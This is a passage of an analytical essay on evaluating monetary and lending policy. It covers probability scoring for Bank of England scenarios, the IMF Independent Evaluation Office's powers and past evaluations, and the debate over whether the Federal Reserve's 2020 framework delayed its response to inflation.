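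Second-round effects are harder to use as a condition because nobody observes them directly. If inflation were higher than in Scenario B despite the same energy prices, the Bank could always conclude that second-round effects had been stronger than it assumed. To prevent this, it would have to say in advance how it would recognise stronger effects, perhaps by wage growth above 4% on a given date. Evaluators would also have to wait, because in Taylor's nine combinations the strength of second-round effects makes little difference to inflation in the first year and matters mainly in the second and third.

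Checking conditional claims tests the Bank's understanding of the economy, but not its judgement of which risks are likely. Testing that judgement requires probabilities, and Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that scenarios normally lack them. The remaining fan charts do not give the MPC's probabilities for current risks, because staff now draw the charts from past forecast errors alone and the MPC describes those risks in words.

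Inflation will almost never follow a published path exactly, so the MPC would have to give probabilities for ranges that do not overlap and that cover every possible outcome. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that inflation in a certain quarter will be below 3%, a 50% chance that it will be from 3% to 5%, and a 20% chance that it will be higher. Evaluators could then use the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts:

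Brier score = (*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *o*₃)²

Here *p*₁ to *p*₃ are the probabilities, and *o* is 1 for the range that contains actual inflation and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If inflation is 4%, the MPC scores 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38. If it is 6%, the MPC scores 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.98. A forecaster with no information who gave each range a one in three chance would score 0.67 in both cases. A single score is weak evidence because unlikely things sometimes happen. The MPC would need many years of scores to build a useful record.

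Bank staff have tried another method that keeps the scenarios and assigns a weight to each. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, turned the April scenarios into probability distributions and combined them:

*g*(*y*) = *w*A *g*A(*y*) + *w*B *g*B(*y*) + *w*C *g*C(*y*)

Here *g*A(*y*) is the probability density of inflation rate *y* under Scenario A, *w*A is that scenario's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Staff chose the weights that brought the combined distribution as close as possible to what British firms expected inflation to be in a year's time. Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, Scenario C one third and Scenario A almost none. An evaluator could later check how much probability the combined distribution had given to inflation rates near the actual rate.

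Scenario A's low weight may only mean that A and B imply similar inflation in the first year, so B can represent both. Scenario C received a third of the weight, although Taylor says staff placed it at roughly the 95th percentile of the outcomes implied by energy options prices. These figures are compatible because the weight reflects firms' views on inflation, while the percentile reflects investors' views on energy. Neither is the MPC's estimate of how likely Scenario C was.

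Brignone and colleagues fitted the weights to firms' expectations, so a score for the combined distribution would mostly measure how well the firms had predicted inflation. To test its own judgement, the MPC would have to choose the weights itself and publish them with the scenarios. Taylor supports giving the public some guidance on probabilities. If the nine members could not agree on one set of weights, the Bank could publish each member's set and use the average. Evaluators could then score each member as well.

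## A standing evaluation office: the IMF since 2001

Bernanke's role in reforming the Bank of England ended with his report, but the IMF's evaluation office, set up in 2001, can return to old subjects and comment on what happened to its advice. It had completed 40 evaluations by June 2026.

### Powers and limits

Under the IMF evaluation office's *Terms of Reference*, the Executive Board appoints the director for a single six-year term, which it may extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances. The director cannot join the IMF's regular staff afterwards, and so has little career reason to please management. But the Board can dismiss the director at any time, and the terms of reference don't require it to give a reason.

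The director's employees have weaker protection. Most full-time employees must come from outside the IMF. Those who came from the IMF's staff have the right to return to their old department if they leave within six years, and outsiders can apply for IMF jobs after three. An evaluator may therefore be writing about future colleagues or managers. The current director, Pablo Moreno, was a member of the Executive Board when it appointed him, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan* (2022). He knows how the Board works, but his office now examines some policies from his time on it.

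The director drafts the office's budget separately from management's budget process, and the Board approves it. The Board has not let it grow in real terms since the 2011 financial year. The office had 18 posts and spent $7.18 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It produces few reports, but they are long. Over the past decade, an evaluation has typically taken 23 months and come with nine background papers, according to its *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025). The office now aims for about 18 months and six papers.

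The director also chooses the topics, and must consult the Board and management but does not need their consent. The office regularly collects suggestions from the Board, management, staff, campaign groups and the public, and makes a list of about ten topics. It discusses the list with the Board and publishes it, and the director then picks one or more.

The terms of reference give the office's director a right to any information that management and staff hold, unless attorney–client privilege protects it. The evaluation policy lists two more exceptions. One is personal information about employees and job candidates. The other is a "zone of privacy" around the managing director, who heads the IMF, and the deputy managing directors. It covers their confidential communications with people outside the IMF, and exchanges within and between their immediate offices. If a department refuses a request,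 the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee tries to mediate, and the Board makes the final decision. Staff must accept interview requests, which the evaluators send them directly without telling their managers.

The office must also avoid interfering with current operations, including loan programmes still in progress. Evaluators therefore set a cut-off date for the period they judge, usually close to the day they send the Board an outline of the evaluation. This protects the IMF's negotiations with governments, but the office's criticism of a loan usually comes too late to change it. The office acknowledges this tension and, on the advice of an outside panel, has begun "early-stage" evaluations of policies that the IMF is still putting into practice.

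Staff can comment on drafts, but the office does not have to follow their comments. After the director approves a report, the office corrects only minor factual errors. The managing director responds in writing to each recommendation before the Board meets. The office then publishes the report with this response and the Board's conclusions, unless the Board decides otherwise in exceptional circumstances.

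### From topic to monitoring report

One recent evaluation examined how the IMF had moved into new policy areas, such as climate change. It went through these steps:

| Step | Who is responsible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the topic | IMF evaluation office | Late 2022 |
| Complete the report, *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* | IMF evaluation office | June 2024 |
| Present an implementation plan to the Evaluation Committee | Management | 25 February 2025 |
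| Endorse the plan | Executive Board | 19 March 2025 |
| Report on progress for the first time | Office of Internal Audit | October 2025 |

The evaluators recommended that the IMF improve how it decides whether to enter a new area, produce budget data showing what each area costs, clarify how surveillance should deal with new areas, and adopt principles for working with other organisations. Management's plan relied mainly on work staff were already doing or planning. It left the question of how far to go into new areas to a general review of surveillance in 2026.

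The Office of Internal Audit checks every year whether staff have carried out management's implementation plans. The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025) counted one of the actions on surveillance as complete because staff had updated their guidance in June 2025, about two and a half years after the evaluation office announced the topic. Management had taken about eight months to present its plan, although the evaluation policy that the evaluation office published later that year allows six.

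Recommendations can lose force when the Board discusses them, because a member who says nothing about a recommendation counts as agreeing with the managing director's response to it. Suppose management opposes a recommendation, three of ten members speak in favour of it, and seven do not mention it. The seven then count as siding with management. The managing director also chairs the Board and sums up its discussion, despite being in charge of the staff under review.

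Management can weaken a recommendation further when it writes the plan. The Board endorses the general recommendation but not the office's specific suggestions, so staff can choose an easier action than the evaluators had in mind. The office may object, and the Evaluation Committee can ask for changes.

### The run-up to the 2008 financial crisis

In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the office compared what the IMF had told its members through its surveillance from 2004 to 2007 with the weaknesses that the crisis later exposed. It read IMF documents and interviewed staff and national officials.

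The evaluators found that the IMF had given few clear warnings of the financial crisis. In the spring of 2007, when the American mortgage market was already in trouble, the IMF's main message was still optimistic. It had largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and Britain, where the crisis did some of its worst damage. Iceland's banks had grown from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to nearly ten times that in 2007, yet IMF staff called its medium-term prospects "enviable". The IMF's regular exercise for identifying countries at risk of a crisis left out the advanced economies.

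The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* had described several of the risks, though only in general terms. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in 2005 that financial innovation might have made a severe crisis more likely. These warnings had little effect on the IMF's overall message.

The evaluators blamed groupthink among the IMF's economists, most of whom had similar training and believed that markets would correct serious problems in large banks. They also said that the departments that studied banks, the world economy and individual countries worked too separately to combine what they knew. Staff were reluctant to challenge the largest members. Some deferred to the expertise of those countries' central banks, and some expected management to take the government's side in a dispute. The evaluators thought that staff had censored themselves even without open political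 pressure.

The evidence for separation between departments seems the strongest, because the IMF published warnings that it left out of its main message. The evidence for groupthink and self-censorship depends more on what people said after the crisis, when they knew who had been wrong. The IMF's culture cannot be the whole explanation, because private forecasters, who had no member governments to offend, also failed to predict the recessions of 2008–09. That culture may still explain why the IMF did no better than outsiders despite its access to governments and central banks.

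Management broadly accepted the recommendations, which included encouraging dissent and combining analysis of banks with analysis of the wider economy. It also pointed to reforms the IMF had already begun. In 2010, for example, the IMF had made regular assessments of the financial sector compulsory for 25 countries and territories whose financial systems mattered most to the rest of the world.

It is much easier to check whether the IMF carries out such assessments than whether its staff have become more willing to contradict a powerful government. In its 2014 report *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation*, the office again listed divisions between departments and too little attention to risk as recurring problems, along with weak guidance from the Board, insufficient knowledge of countries' circumstances, and unequal treatment of members. The report says little about whether the reforms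 had worked, because most of the evaluations it drew on were finished before 2011.

### The 2014 evaluation of forecasts

The office had firmer evidence for *IMF Forecasts* (2014), because old forecasts leave a numerical record. The evaluators analysed *World Economic Outlook* forecasts from 1990 to 2011 for all member countries, reviewed earlier studies and surveyed people who used the forecasts. They had access to staff and internal documents but still needed considerable time and effort to find out exactly how the IMF produced its forecasts, so some governments were probably right to complain about a lack of transparency.

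The IMF overpredicted growth mainly during recessions and crises. Private forecasts were about as accurate as the IMF's, both then and in normal years. Most country officials trusted the integrity of the IMF's forecasts. The process for medium-term forecasts was less developed than the one for short-term forecasts, and the IMF did not check the medium-term forecasts for consistency across countries in the same way.

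The IMF's forecasts for its loan programmes had a more serious problem. Short-term forecasts of growth and inflation were unbiased in most programmes, but they tended to be too optimistic in high-profile programmes with "exceptional access", meaning loans above the IMF's normal limits. These programmes accounted for over 80% of the money the IMF had paid out.

A bias like this can be small when all programmes count equally but large when they are weighted by loan size. Suppose the IMF lends to ten countries, and two of them receive 80% of the money. Growth falls two percentage points short of the forecast in those two countries and matches the forecast in the other eight. The average forecast error is then −0.4 points per programme, but −1.6 points when weighted by loan size.

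Optimism about growth can also make a government's debt look safer than it is. If taxes cover all spending except interest, and the government borrows to pay the interest, its debt as a share of GDP develops like this:

debt ratio next year = debt ratio now × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + GDP growth rate)

Growth here includes inflation. Take a country with debt of 120% of GDP and an interest rate of 4%. The ratio stays at 120% if GDP grows by 4% a year, but rises to about 139% in five years if GDP grows by 1% a year. A growth forecast that is three points too high can hide a debt problem that should have ruled out the loan.

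The optimism may come from the negotiations. The borrowing government wants to avoid deeper spending cuts, the IMF needs to show that the programme will work, and a high growth forecast helps both. But the IMF makes its largest loans in severe crises, when forecasters tend to overpredict growth, so the pattern could also arise without any pressure from the negotiations. The bias had usually shrunk or reversed by the programme's first review, about three months after it began. This fits both explanations, because by then staff had new data and the government had its loan.

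The evaluators also found that the IMF did not make full use of its procedures for learning from forecast errors. The IMF commissioned outside studies of its forecasts but needed a more structured way to share and act on their recommendations. The evaluators wanted clearer guidance on methods for the economists who forecast individual countries, and easier public access to past forecasts. A year earlier, Blanchard and Leigh's work on fiscal multipliers had shown that IMF economists could find an important error in their own forecasts, but one study led by the head of research does not replace a routine that covers every country team.

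### Missing documents on the euro-area loans

The office had more trouble with evidence in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), which evaluates loans the IMF made together with European institutions during the euro-area debt crisis. One of its main subjects is the May 2010 loan to Greece, which the IMF approved without first requiring Greece to restructure its debts.

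The IMF's rules allowed such a large loan only if the borrower's debt was sustainable with high probability. Staff could not say this about Greece, so when the Board approved the Greek loan, it also created an exemption for cases in which a crisis might spread to other countries. The evaluators found that the IMF had not reviewed this change as carefully as it normally would for such an important decision.

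The evaluators could not fully establish how the IMF had reached its decisions. Staff had prepared documents on some sensitive matters outside the usual channels, and on others the evaluators could find no written records. They could not work out how responsibility was divided between management and staff, and in some cases they could not tell who had made a decision or what information had been available at the time. They also complained that their terms of reference did not make clear what they could evaluate, and that there was no agreed procedure for dealing with staff.

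Gaps in the records made the report easier to dispute. The office recommended procedures to limit political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. Christine Lagarde, then managing director, supported the principle of independent analysis but rejected the recommendation's premise, saying the office had failed to establish it. Evaluators can hardly answer such an objection without records, which management is responsible for keeping.

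The 2025 evaluation policy addresses some of these complaints by explaining how evaluators request documents, who settles disputes, and how evaluators choose a cut-off date. But the zone of privacy would cover confidential messages between the managing director and European leaders, which might be the best evidence of political pressure. The right to request documents also does not help evaluators when no written record exists.

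### Large loans, ten years later

The office returned to the rules for large loans in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy*, which the Board discussed in December 2024. The evaluation covers 38 loan arrangements between 2002, when the IMF adopted the policy, and mid-2023. To qualify, a country must meet four criteria, which the annual report sets out:

- It has, or could soon have, an exceptional shortage of foreign currency that a loan within the normal limits cannot cover.
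- Its public debt is sustainable in the medium term with high probability.
- It is likely to regain access to private lenders in time to repay the IMF.
- Its policy programme has a reasonably strong chance of success, taking into account whether the government is able to carry it out.

The last three criteria depend on forecasts, and the evaluators found that staff's judgements were sometimes too optimistic or supported by too little analysis. Only about a third of the programmes succeeded, a record similar to that of smaller loans, even though the criteria were supposed to set a higher standard. Because governments had done most of what they agreed to do, the evaluators suspected faults in the design of the programmes, including overoptimistic forecasts. Staff rarely changed their assessment of the criteria after a programme had begun.

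Critics suspect that staff sometimes decide to lend first and then choose forecasts that let the country qualify. The evaluators found no direct evidence of this "reverse engineering". Such evidence would be hard to find, since a forecaster under pressure and one who is honestly optimistic can publish the same number. Comparing the published forecasts with the staff's earlier drafts could help by showing whether growth forecasts tended to rise during negotiations without good economic news.

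The office found in 2014, and again in 2024, that forecasts in large programmes were optimistic. The IMF had not comprehensively reviewed the policy since 2004, although it had changed the rules, partly in response to individual countries. The evaluators recommended a dedicated review, with regular ones to follow. The Board broadly supported this and the other four recommendations. However, management plans to begin the dedicated review only after the IMF has finished another one, on the design and conditions of its loan programmes. The IMF had already postponed that review to the 2026–27 financial years.

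### Recommendations accepted and carried out

Since June 2024 the office has completed four evaluations with a total of 16 main recommendations:

| Evaluation | Completed | Main recommendations | Response | Implementation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IMF's mandate | June 2024 | 4 | Board endorsed a plan that addresses all four | March 2025 |
| Exceptional access | December 2024 | 5 | Broad support from the Board for all five | Summer 2025 |
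| Fiscal policy advice | December 2025 | 4 | Broad support from the Board for all four | In preparation in April 2026 |
| Climate change | May 2026 | 3 | Managing director supports all three, with qualifications | Promised |

The high acceptance rate partly reflects how general the recommendations are. For example, the IMF evaluation office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) says that its evaluation of fiscal policy advice called on the IMF to give clearer and more specific advice on government budgets and to make fuller use of its analytical tools. Few Board members would oppose either recommendation. The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) describes the findings more bluntly and says they confirm much of what campaign groups had already found.

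Responses to the climate evaluation differed similarly. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva highlighted the finding that the IMF's climate work had been of high value to members and promised a plan "consistent with resource constraints". The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) instead emphasized how unevenly the IMF had included climate in its surveillance and lending.

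The monitoring reports give a better idea of what happens after the Board has accepted a recommendation. Each plan breaks the recommendations down into actions with target dates, and the Office of Internal Audit counts how many staff have completed:

| | November 2024 report | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Actions assessed | 91 | 48 |
| Completed | 49 (54%) | 24 (50%) |
| Still open | 42 | 24 |
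| Overdue, as a share of open actions | 13 (31%) | 16 (67%) |

Staff completed about half of the actions in both years, well above the average of 35% over the seven monitoring reports up to 2024. If staff completed 35% of the open actions every year, more than a quarter would still be open after three years, compared with about an eighth at 50% a year. The share of overdue actions more than doubled between the two reports, partly because staff had completed many of the other actions. Of the 16 overdue actions in 2025, six were waiting for a single guidance note on the IMF's training and technical help, and two for the postponed review of loan programmes.

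Some old actions left the list because the IMF changed them. In 2019 the Board sorted 24 actions that had fallen behind into four categories, and in 2022 the IMF rewrote eight of them. Rewriting an action may be sensible when it no longer fits the problem, but it also means that a completed action is not always the one management originally promised.

The monitoring report does not assess whether the actions solved the problem the evaluators had found. After the 2025 report, Board members shared the evaluation office's doubts about one completed action, a new measure of how long staff stay with a country. They were not sure it would do enough to ensure continuity and advice that fits the country, especially in fragile and small states.

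The Office of Internal Audit says that the IMF evaluation office is best placed to judge whether actions have worked, for example by revisiting earlier evaluations. The annual report lists ten such updates, completed between 2013 and 2019. They cover evaluations from 2002 to 2009, but not those of 2011, 2014 or 2016. The exceptional-access evaluation came closest to revisiting the forecasts for large loans, and found that the optimism had persisted.

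### Outside evaluations of the office

Outside panels have evaluated the office itself four times, in 2006, 2013, 2018 and 2024, according to the IMF (2024). They have generally had a higher opinion of its work than of its influence.

The 2013 panel consisted of José Antonio Ocampo, Stephen Pickford and Cyrus Rustomjee. They concluded that the office had strengthened the IMF's credibility, but that the process for carrying out its recommendations was "not working well", as the Bretton Woods Project reported in *IEO* (2013). They also described some relationships between management and the office's staff as "antagonistic", and wanted to change how the Board approved recommendations to reduce management's conflicts of interest. At the time, the department that coordinated management's implementation plans also prepared the monitoring reports on them. The Office of Internal Audit took over the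 monitoring in February 2014.

Five years later, the next panel still found that the office had "too little impact". According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018), both the Board and the managing director were often unconvinced by the office's recommendations. All three panel members had previously served as IMF governors, executive directors or alternates, which makes their criticism more convincing than praise from them would be.

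The fourth panel's report, *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), was more positive. In its *Response to the Report of the Fourth External Evaluation of the IEO* (2024), the IEO welcomed the panel's view that the office had continued to build its reputation through independence and careful methods. The panel made recommendations in six areas, including early-stage evaluations, staffing, the choice of topics and the follow-up process. The Board endorsed all except the one on joint evaluations with other international financial institutions, according to the IMF's *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations From The 2024 External Evaluation*.

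Since then, the office has gained three permanent posts by moving money from outside contracts, and it has published its first evaluation policy. If management postpones an important part of a plan to a later review, the office can now discuss with staff whether that review will do what the Board endorsed, and can take any disagreement to the Evaluation Committee. The exceptional-access plan will be an early test of this arrangement, because most of the plan depends on a review that has no fixed date.

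## A scheduled review of the policy framework: the Federal Reserve in 2019–2020 and 2025

The IMF went 20 years without a comprehensive review of its rules for large loans. The Federal Reserve has tried to prevent such gaps by promising a public review of its policy framework roughly every five years. In the first review, in 2019–2020, the FOMC adapted its strategy to a decade of low inflation. Inflation rose above 2% seven months later and kept rising. In the second review, in 2025, the committee removed most of what it had added in the first.

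### The problem in 2019

From 2012 to 2018 the FOMC reaffirmed its strategy statement every January, usually without important changes. According to the Brookings podcast *How will the Federal Reserve revise its framework in 2025?*, the idea of a regular review came from a paper that economists discussed in 2018 at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

For the first review, policymakers met members of the public at Fed Listens events, academics presented papers at a research conference, and staff prepared analysis for the FOMC's discussions. *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the committee did not reconsider its 2% inflation goal in either review.

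The committee was worried about interest rates near zero. It had cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. A central bank cannot cut much further, because people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank. Economists call this limit the effective lower bound.

Low inflation makes the lower limit on interest rates more of a problem. Suppose the economy is in balance when interest rates are 0.5 percentage points above expected inflation. If people expect inflation of 2%, the normal policy rate is 2.5%, and the central bank can cut it by 2.5 points in a recession before reaching zero. If years of low inflation reduce expectations to 1.5%, the normal rate falls to 2%, and the bank can cut it by only 2 points.

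Many policymakers also thought that they had raised interest rates too early in 2015, and so had held back job growth to prevent inflation that was not coming. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, describe how this view formed. (Kohn is a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve.) In December 2015 the FOMC thought that unemployment of 4.9% was consistent with maximum employment. Unemployment was 5% and falling, so the committee began to raise rates before inflation had reached 2%. By July 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.7%, yet inflation was still below 2%.

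This experience suggested a flat Phillips curve, meaning that low unemployment does little to raise inflation. If that is true, a central bank can let employment grow for longer with little risk of higher inflation.

### The changes of August 2020

One of the FOMC's two main changes to its statement was to adopt a strategy called flexible average inflation targeting. After inflation had run persistently below 2%, the committee would make up for it by aiming for inflation moderately above 2% for some time, so that inflation averaged 2%.

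Suppose that inflation has been 1.6% for five years and the committee wants to bring the average back to 2% over the next three. The inflation rate it needs, *x*, solves

(5 × 1.6 + 3 × *x*) / 8 = 2

so *x* is about 2.7%. More generally, after *n* years at a rate of *p*, a central bank that wants to make up the difference in *m* years needs

*x* = 2 + *n*(2 − *p*) / *m*

In the example, inflation would have to run at 4% if the committee allowed one year, but only 2.2% if it allowed ten.

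The FOMC adopted no such formula. It did not say how many past years counted, how long it would take to make up for them, or how large an overshoot it would accept. Richard Clarida, the vice chair who led the development of the framework, calculated his own average from August 2020 onward, so earlier low inflation did not count. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* recounts that Brian Sack and William English, two former Fed economists, thought the strategy was too vague to shape public expectations. This is a serious weakness because a promise of future inflation helps an economy at the lower bound mainly by changing expectations.

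The strategy was also one-sided, because the committee did not promise to make up for high inflation. After three years at 5%, inflation would have to average 0.2% for the next five years to bring the eight-year average down to 2%. A central bank would probably have to cause a long slump to achieve that.

The other change was that the committee would respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than to "deviations" in either direction. High employment would no longer be a reason to raise interest rates unless there were signs of unwanted inflation or other risks.

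Eggertsson and Kohn use a simple model to show that this one-sided goal raises average inflation when policy works with a lag. An even simpler example gives the idea. Let *s* be the number of points by which policy raises employment. After the committee has chosen *s*, a shock adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. Each point of employment above the maximum adds *k* points to inflation, and each point below subtracts *k*. A committee that dislikes deviations in both directions wants to minimise the average of

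(employment − maximum)² + (inflation − 2)²

and chooses *s* = 0. A committee that stops counting employment above the maximum as a cost chooses

*s* = 1 / (1 + 2*k*²)

If the Phillips curve is flat, with *k* at 0.1, then *s* is 0.98 and the extra jobs come with inflation that averages only 0.1 percentage points above target. But if the committee believes *k* is 0.1 when it is really 1, the same policy raises average inflation by nearly 1 percentage point.

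Eggertsson and Kohn acknowledge that the FOMC introduced this bias deliberately, to offset the lower bound's downward pull on inflation. Doing so is sensible if the economy keeps returning to the lower bound and the Phillips curve stays flat.

### The guidance of September 2020

The August statement contained no rule for when to raise interest rates. The FOMC supplied one three weeks later as forward guidance, which means telling the public in advance how policy will develop. It expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Taken literally, this gave the following instructions:

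| | Inflation condition not met | Inflation condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Employment below maximum | Hold rates | Hold rates |
| Employment at maximum | Hold rates | Raise rates |

In 2021 inflation was high but the committee still considered employment too low, so its guidance required it to hold rates however high inflation went. The guidance included a clause that let the committee change course if new risks threatened its goals, but the committee never used it.

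In December 2020 the Federal Reserve added guidance on its bond purchases, which lower longer-term interest rates. It said it would buy at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. This condition was weaker than the one for raising interest rates, which required it to reach the goals.

Inflation over the previous 12 months passed 2% in March 2021 and peaked at 6.8% in June 2022. The inflation measure here is the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the FOMC uses for its target. These are the figures and decisions at four FOMC meetings:

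| Meeting | Inflation | Unemployment | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.6% | – | Many thought employment was still far from its maximum |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 5.2% | Even those keenest to raise rates suggested the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | About 5% | 4.2% | Inflation condition more than met, but rates held until employment reached its maximum |
| March 2022 | Above 5%, excluding food and energy | 3.8% | First rate rise |

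### Evidence that the framework delayed the response

Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve’s 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, tried to establish why the FOMC waited by reading its statements, minutes and reports to Congress up to the end of 2022, and speeches by four senior officials. They concluded that policymakers had felt bound to reach maximum employment before fighting inflation, and had defined maximum employment very ambitiously.

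In September 2021, New York Fed president John Williams said demand for workers was very high but still saw "a long way to go" to maximum employment. In May 2022, he said the economy had reached it and called the labour market "sizzling hot". The 2020 statement had described maximum employment as "broad-based and inclusive", and Fed chair Jerome Powell had linked that description to the benefits of a strong labour market for poorer communities.

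The best evidence is the minutes of December 2021, when participants agreed that inflation had more than met their condition but the committee still planned to hold rates until employment reached its maximum. The evidence from earlier in the year is less clear, because policymakers then had two reasons to wait. They thought employment was too low, and they expected inflation to fall by itself. The documents can't show which reason would have been enough on its own.

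Eggertsson and Kohn also find that the framework contributed, but they blame different parts of it. They compare the wording of the 2012 and 2020 statements, model the one-sided goal, and then recount the inflation surge. They admit that their account deliberately gives the framework too much weight, because they use the surge to stress-test it.

| Feature of the 2020 strategy | Eggertsson and Kohn | Romer and Romer |
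|---|---|---|
| Making up for low inflation | Important | Little effect |
| Responding only to shortfalls of employment | Important | Little effect |
| An ambitious view of maximum employment | Contributed, since the labour market was tighter than the committee thought | Most important |
| Waiting for results instead of acting on forecasts | Contributed, through the September guidance | Contributed |

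Romer and Romer argue that the shortfalls language did not delay rate increases. Until March 2022 the committee thought employment was below its maximum, so the old wording would have given it the same reason to wait. This seems right for 2021, although the new wording may have encouraged the committee to look for shortfalls.

They dismiss average inflation targeting because inflation made up for past shortfalls so quickly. From August 2020 to May 2021, it averaged an annual rate of 3.8%. This conclusion depends partly on Clarida's starting date, but counting earlier years would not change it much. In the earlier example, five years at 1.6% leave a deficit of 2 percentage points. Inflation of 3.8% would make that up in about 13 months, so a committee that counted those years would have been free to act by September 2021, six months before the Fed did.

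Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion with a statistical method. They estimated how the Fed's interest rate responded to inflation before and after 2020:

before 2020: interest rate = *a* + *b* × current inflation + other terms

after 2020: interest rate = *a* + *b* × average inflation + other terms

The second equation fits the later years better, as expected if the Fed was targeting average inflation. But average inflation rises more slowly than current inflation, so a committee that waited for any other reason would produce a similar pattern. The later period also contains only one inflation surge. The minutes are better evidence, because in them the FOMC says plainly that employment was the remaining obstacle.

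A third method uses financial market data. Romer and Romer report that Bocola and his co-authors used daily data to examine how expected interest rates moved when expected inflation rose, and found that this relationship had shifted. Investors may therefore have expected the Fed to respond less strongly to inflation. But the method cannot show which part of the framework caused the shift, and investors may have reacted less because they thought inflation would be temporary.

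### The case for other explanations

The main alternative explanation is that the FOMC acted on a bad forecast. In June 2021 its members' median projection was that inflation would be 3.4% over the year to the fourth quarter and fall to slightly above 2% in 2022 and 2023. Fed staff and almost all private forecasters also thought most of the rise was temporary. If they had been right, there would have been little reason to raise rates under any framework. Powell made this argument in August 2021, when he warned that a rate rise would take effect only after the problem had passed and would reduce employment unnecessarily.

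Romer and Romer agree that the forecast contributed to the delay. It explains less of the delay from September onwards, when the committee expected shortages to push up prices for longer. By the autumn, policymakers also correctly expected to reach maximum employment soon, but they waited until they had reached it. They had decided in 2020 to rely less on forecasts because their forecasts had misled them in 2015. Romer and Romer think a central bank should respond to bad forecasts by improving them, because monetary policy takes too long to work for the bank to ignore the future.

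Another view is that the strategy was sound but the FOMC carried it out badly. In *Considerations for a Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy Framework* (2024), Evans, the former president of the Chicago Fed, defends the 2020 framework as broad and flexible enough for many conditions. In the published version, he calls the late response a "tactical glitch". He helped to adopt the framework, so he is also defending his own decision.

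The August statement partly supports him. In it the committee said that if its two goals conflicted, it would consider how far it was from each. It could have raised rates in the autumn of 2021 without breaking that promise. The September guidance, read literally, allowed a rise only if the committee invoked the general clause on risks.

But the FOMC saw the guidance as part of carrying out the new framework. Powell said it reflected the new strategy and later called it a forceful implementation, and Clarida said the committee had changed its guidance to match the framework. Eggertsson and Kohn acknowledge that the guidance arguably went further than the framework required, and that the two are hard to separate because they came so close together. The guidance constrained the committee more tightly, but the framework deserves part of the blame, because the committee that wrote it implemented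 it this way at its very next meeting.

The bond purchases may have added to the delay. Many participants wanted to stop buying bonds before they raised rates, and they had promised plenty of notice before slowing the purchases. Romer and Romer doubt that this mattered much. In December 2021 the committee doubled the pace at which it was reducing its purchases, without giving long notice.

When Powell presented the 2025 changes, he said that the idea of an intentional, moderate overshoot had "proved irrelevant", because the inflation that came was neither intentional nor moderate. He also denied that "shortfalls" had been a promise never to act early. Leduc and colleagues go further and argue that nothing in the 2020 framework prevented a forceful response, as the committee's later rate rises proved. Those rises show that the framework allowed strong action in 2022, but it may still have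 contributed to the delay in 2021.

Fed staff who compared countries for the 2025 review found that inflation had surged under many different policy frameworks. They attributed this to shortages, strong demand and generous government spending, and thought differences in policy had mattered less. The comparison is good evidence that the Fed's framework did not cause most of the inflation. It is weaker evidence that the framework did not delay the Fed's rate increases, although the Bank of England, which had no strategy of making up for past low inflation, started raising rates only three months before the Fed.

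Raising rates earlier could also have had only a limited effect on peak inflation. If American rate rises take as long to work as British ones, 18 to 24 months, a first rise in June 2021 would have had its full effect between December 2022 and June 2023, after inflation had peaked. Eggertsson and Kohn claim only that earlier action would probably have lowered inflation somewhat and let the Fed raise rates more gradually.

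The framework therefore probably delayed the FOMC's response to inflation by a few months, mainly through its employment goal and the September guidance. Any benefits have to be weighed against this delay. Employ America, which campaigns for full employment, disputes Romer and Romer's emphasis in *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* and credits the shortfalls language with helping the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. The language's effect on employment is as hard to estimate as its effect on inflation.

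### Whether the first review considered high inflation

The FOMC wrote its 2020 statement as if the next problem would resemble the last. It said that "downward" risks to employment and inflation had increased because interest rates were so close to zero, but it did not mention a corresponding risk of high inflation. Christina Romer said at a Brookings event in 2024 that the framework "almost didn't recognize" that very high inflation was possible.

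*Comments on “The Inflation Surge of the 2020s”* (Meade, 2023) describes a paper that the economists Janice Eberly, James Stock and Jonathan Wright wrote for the Fed's 2019–2020 review. They assessed the Fed's policies from 2009 onwards and concluded that forward guidance and bond purchases would have helped the recovery more if the Fed had used them sooner and more forcefully. This was useful advice for another slow recovery, but the period they studied included no high inflation, so their assessment could not show what the same policies would do when inflation was high.

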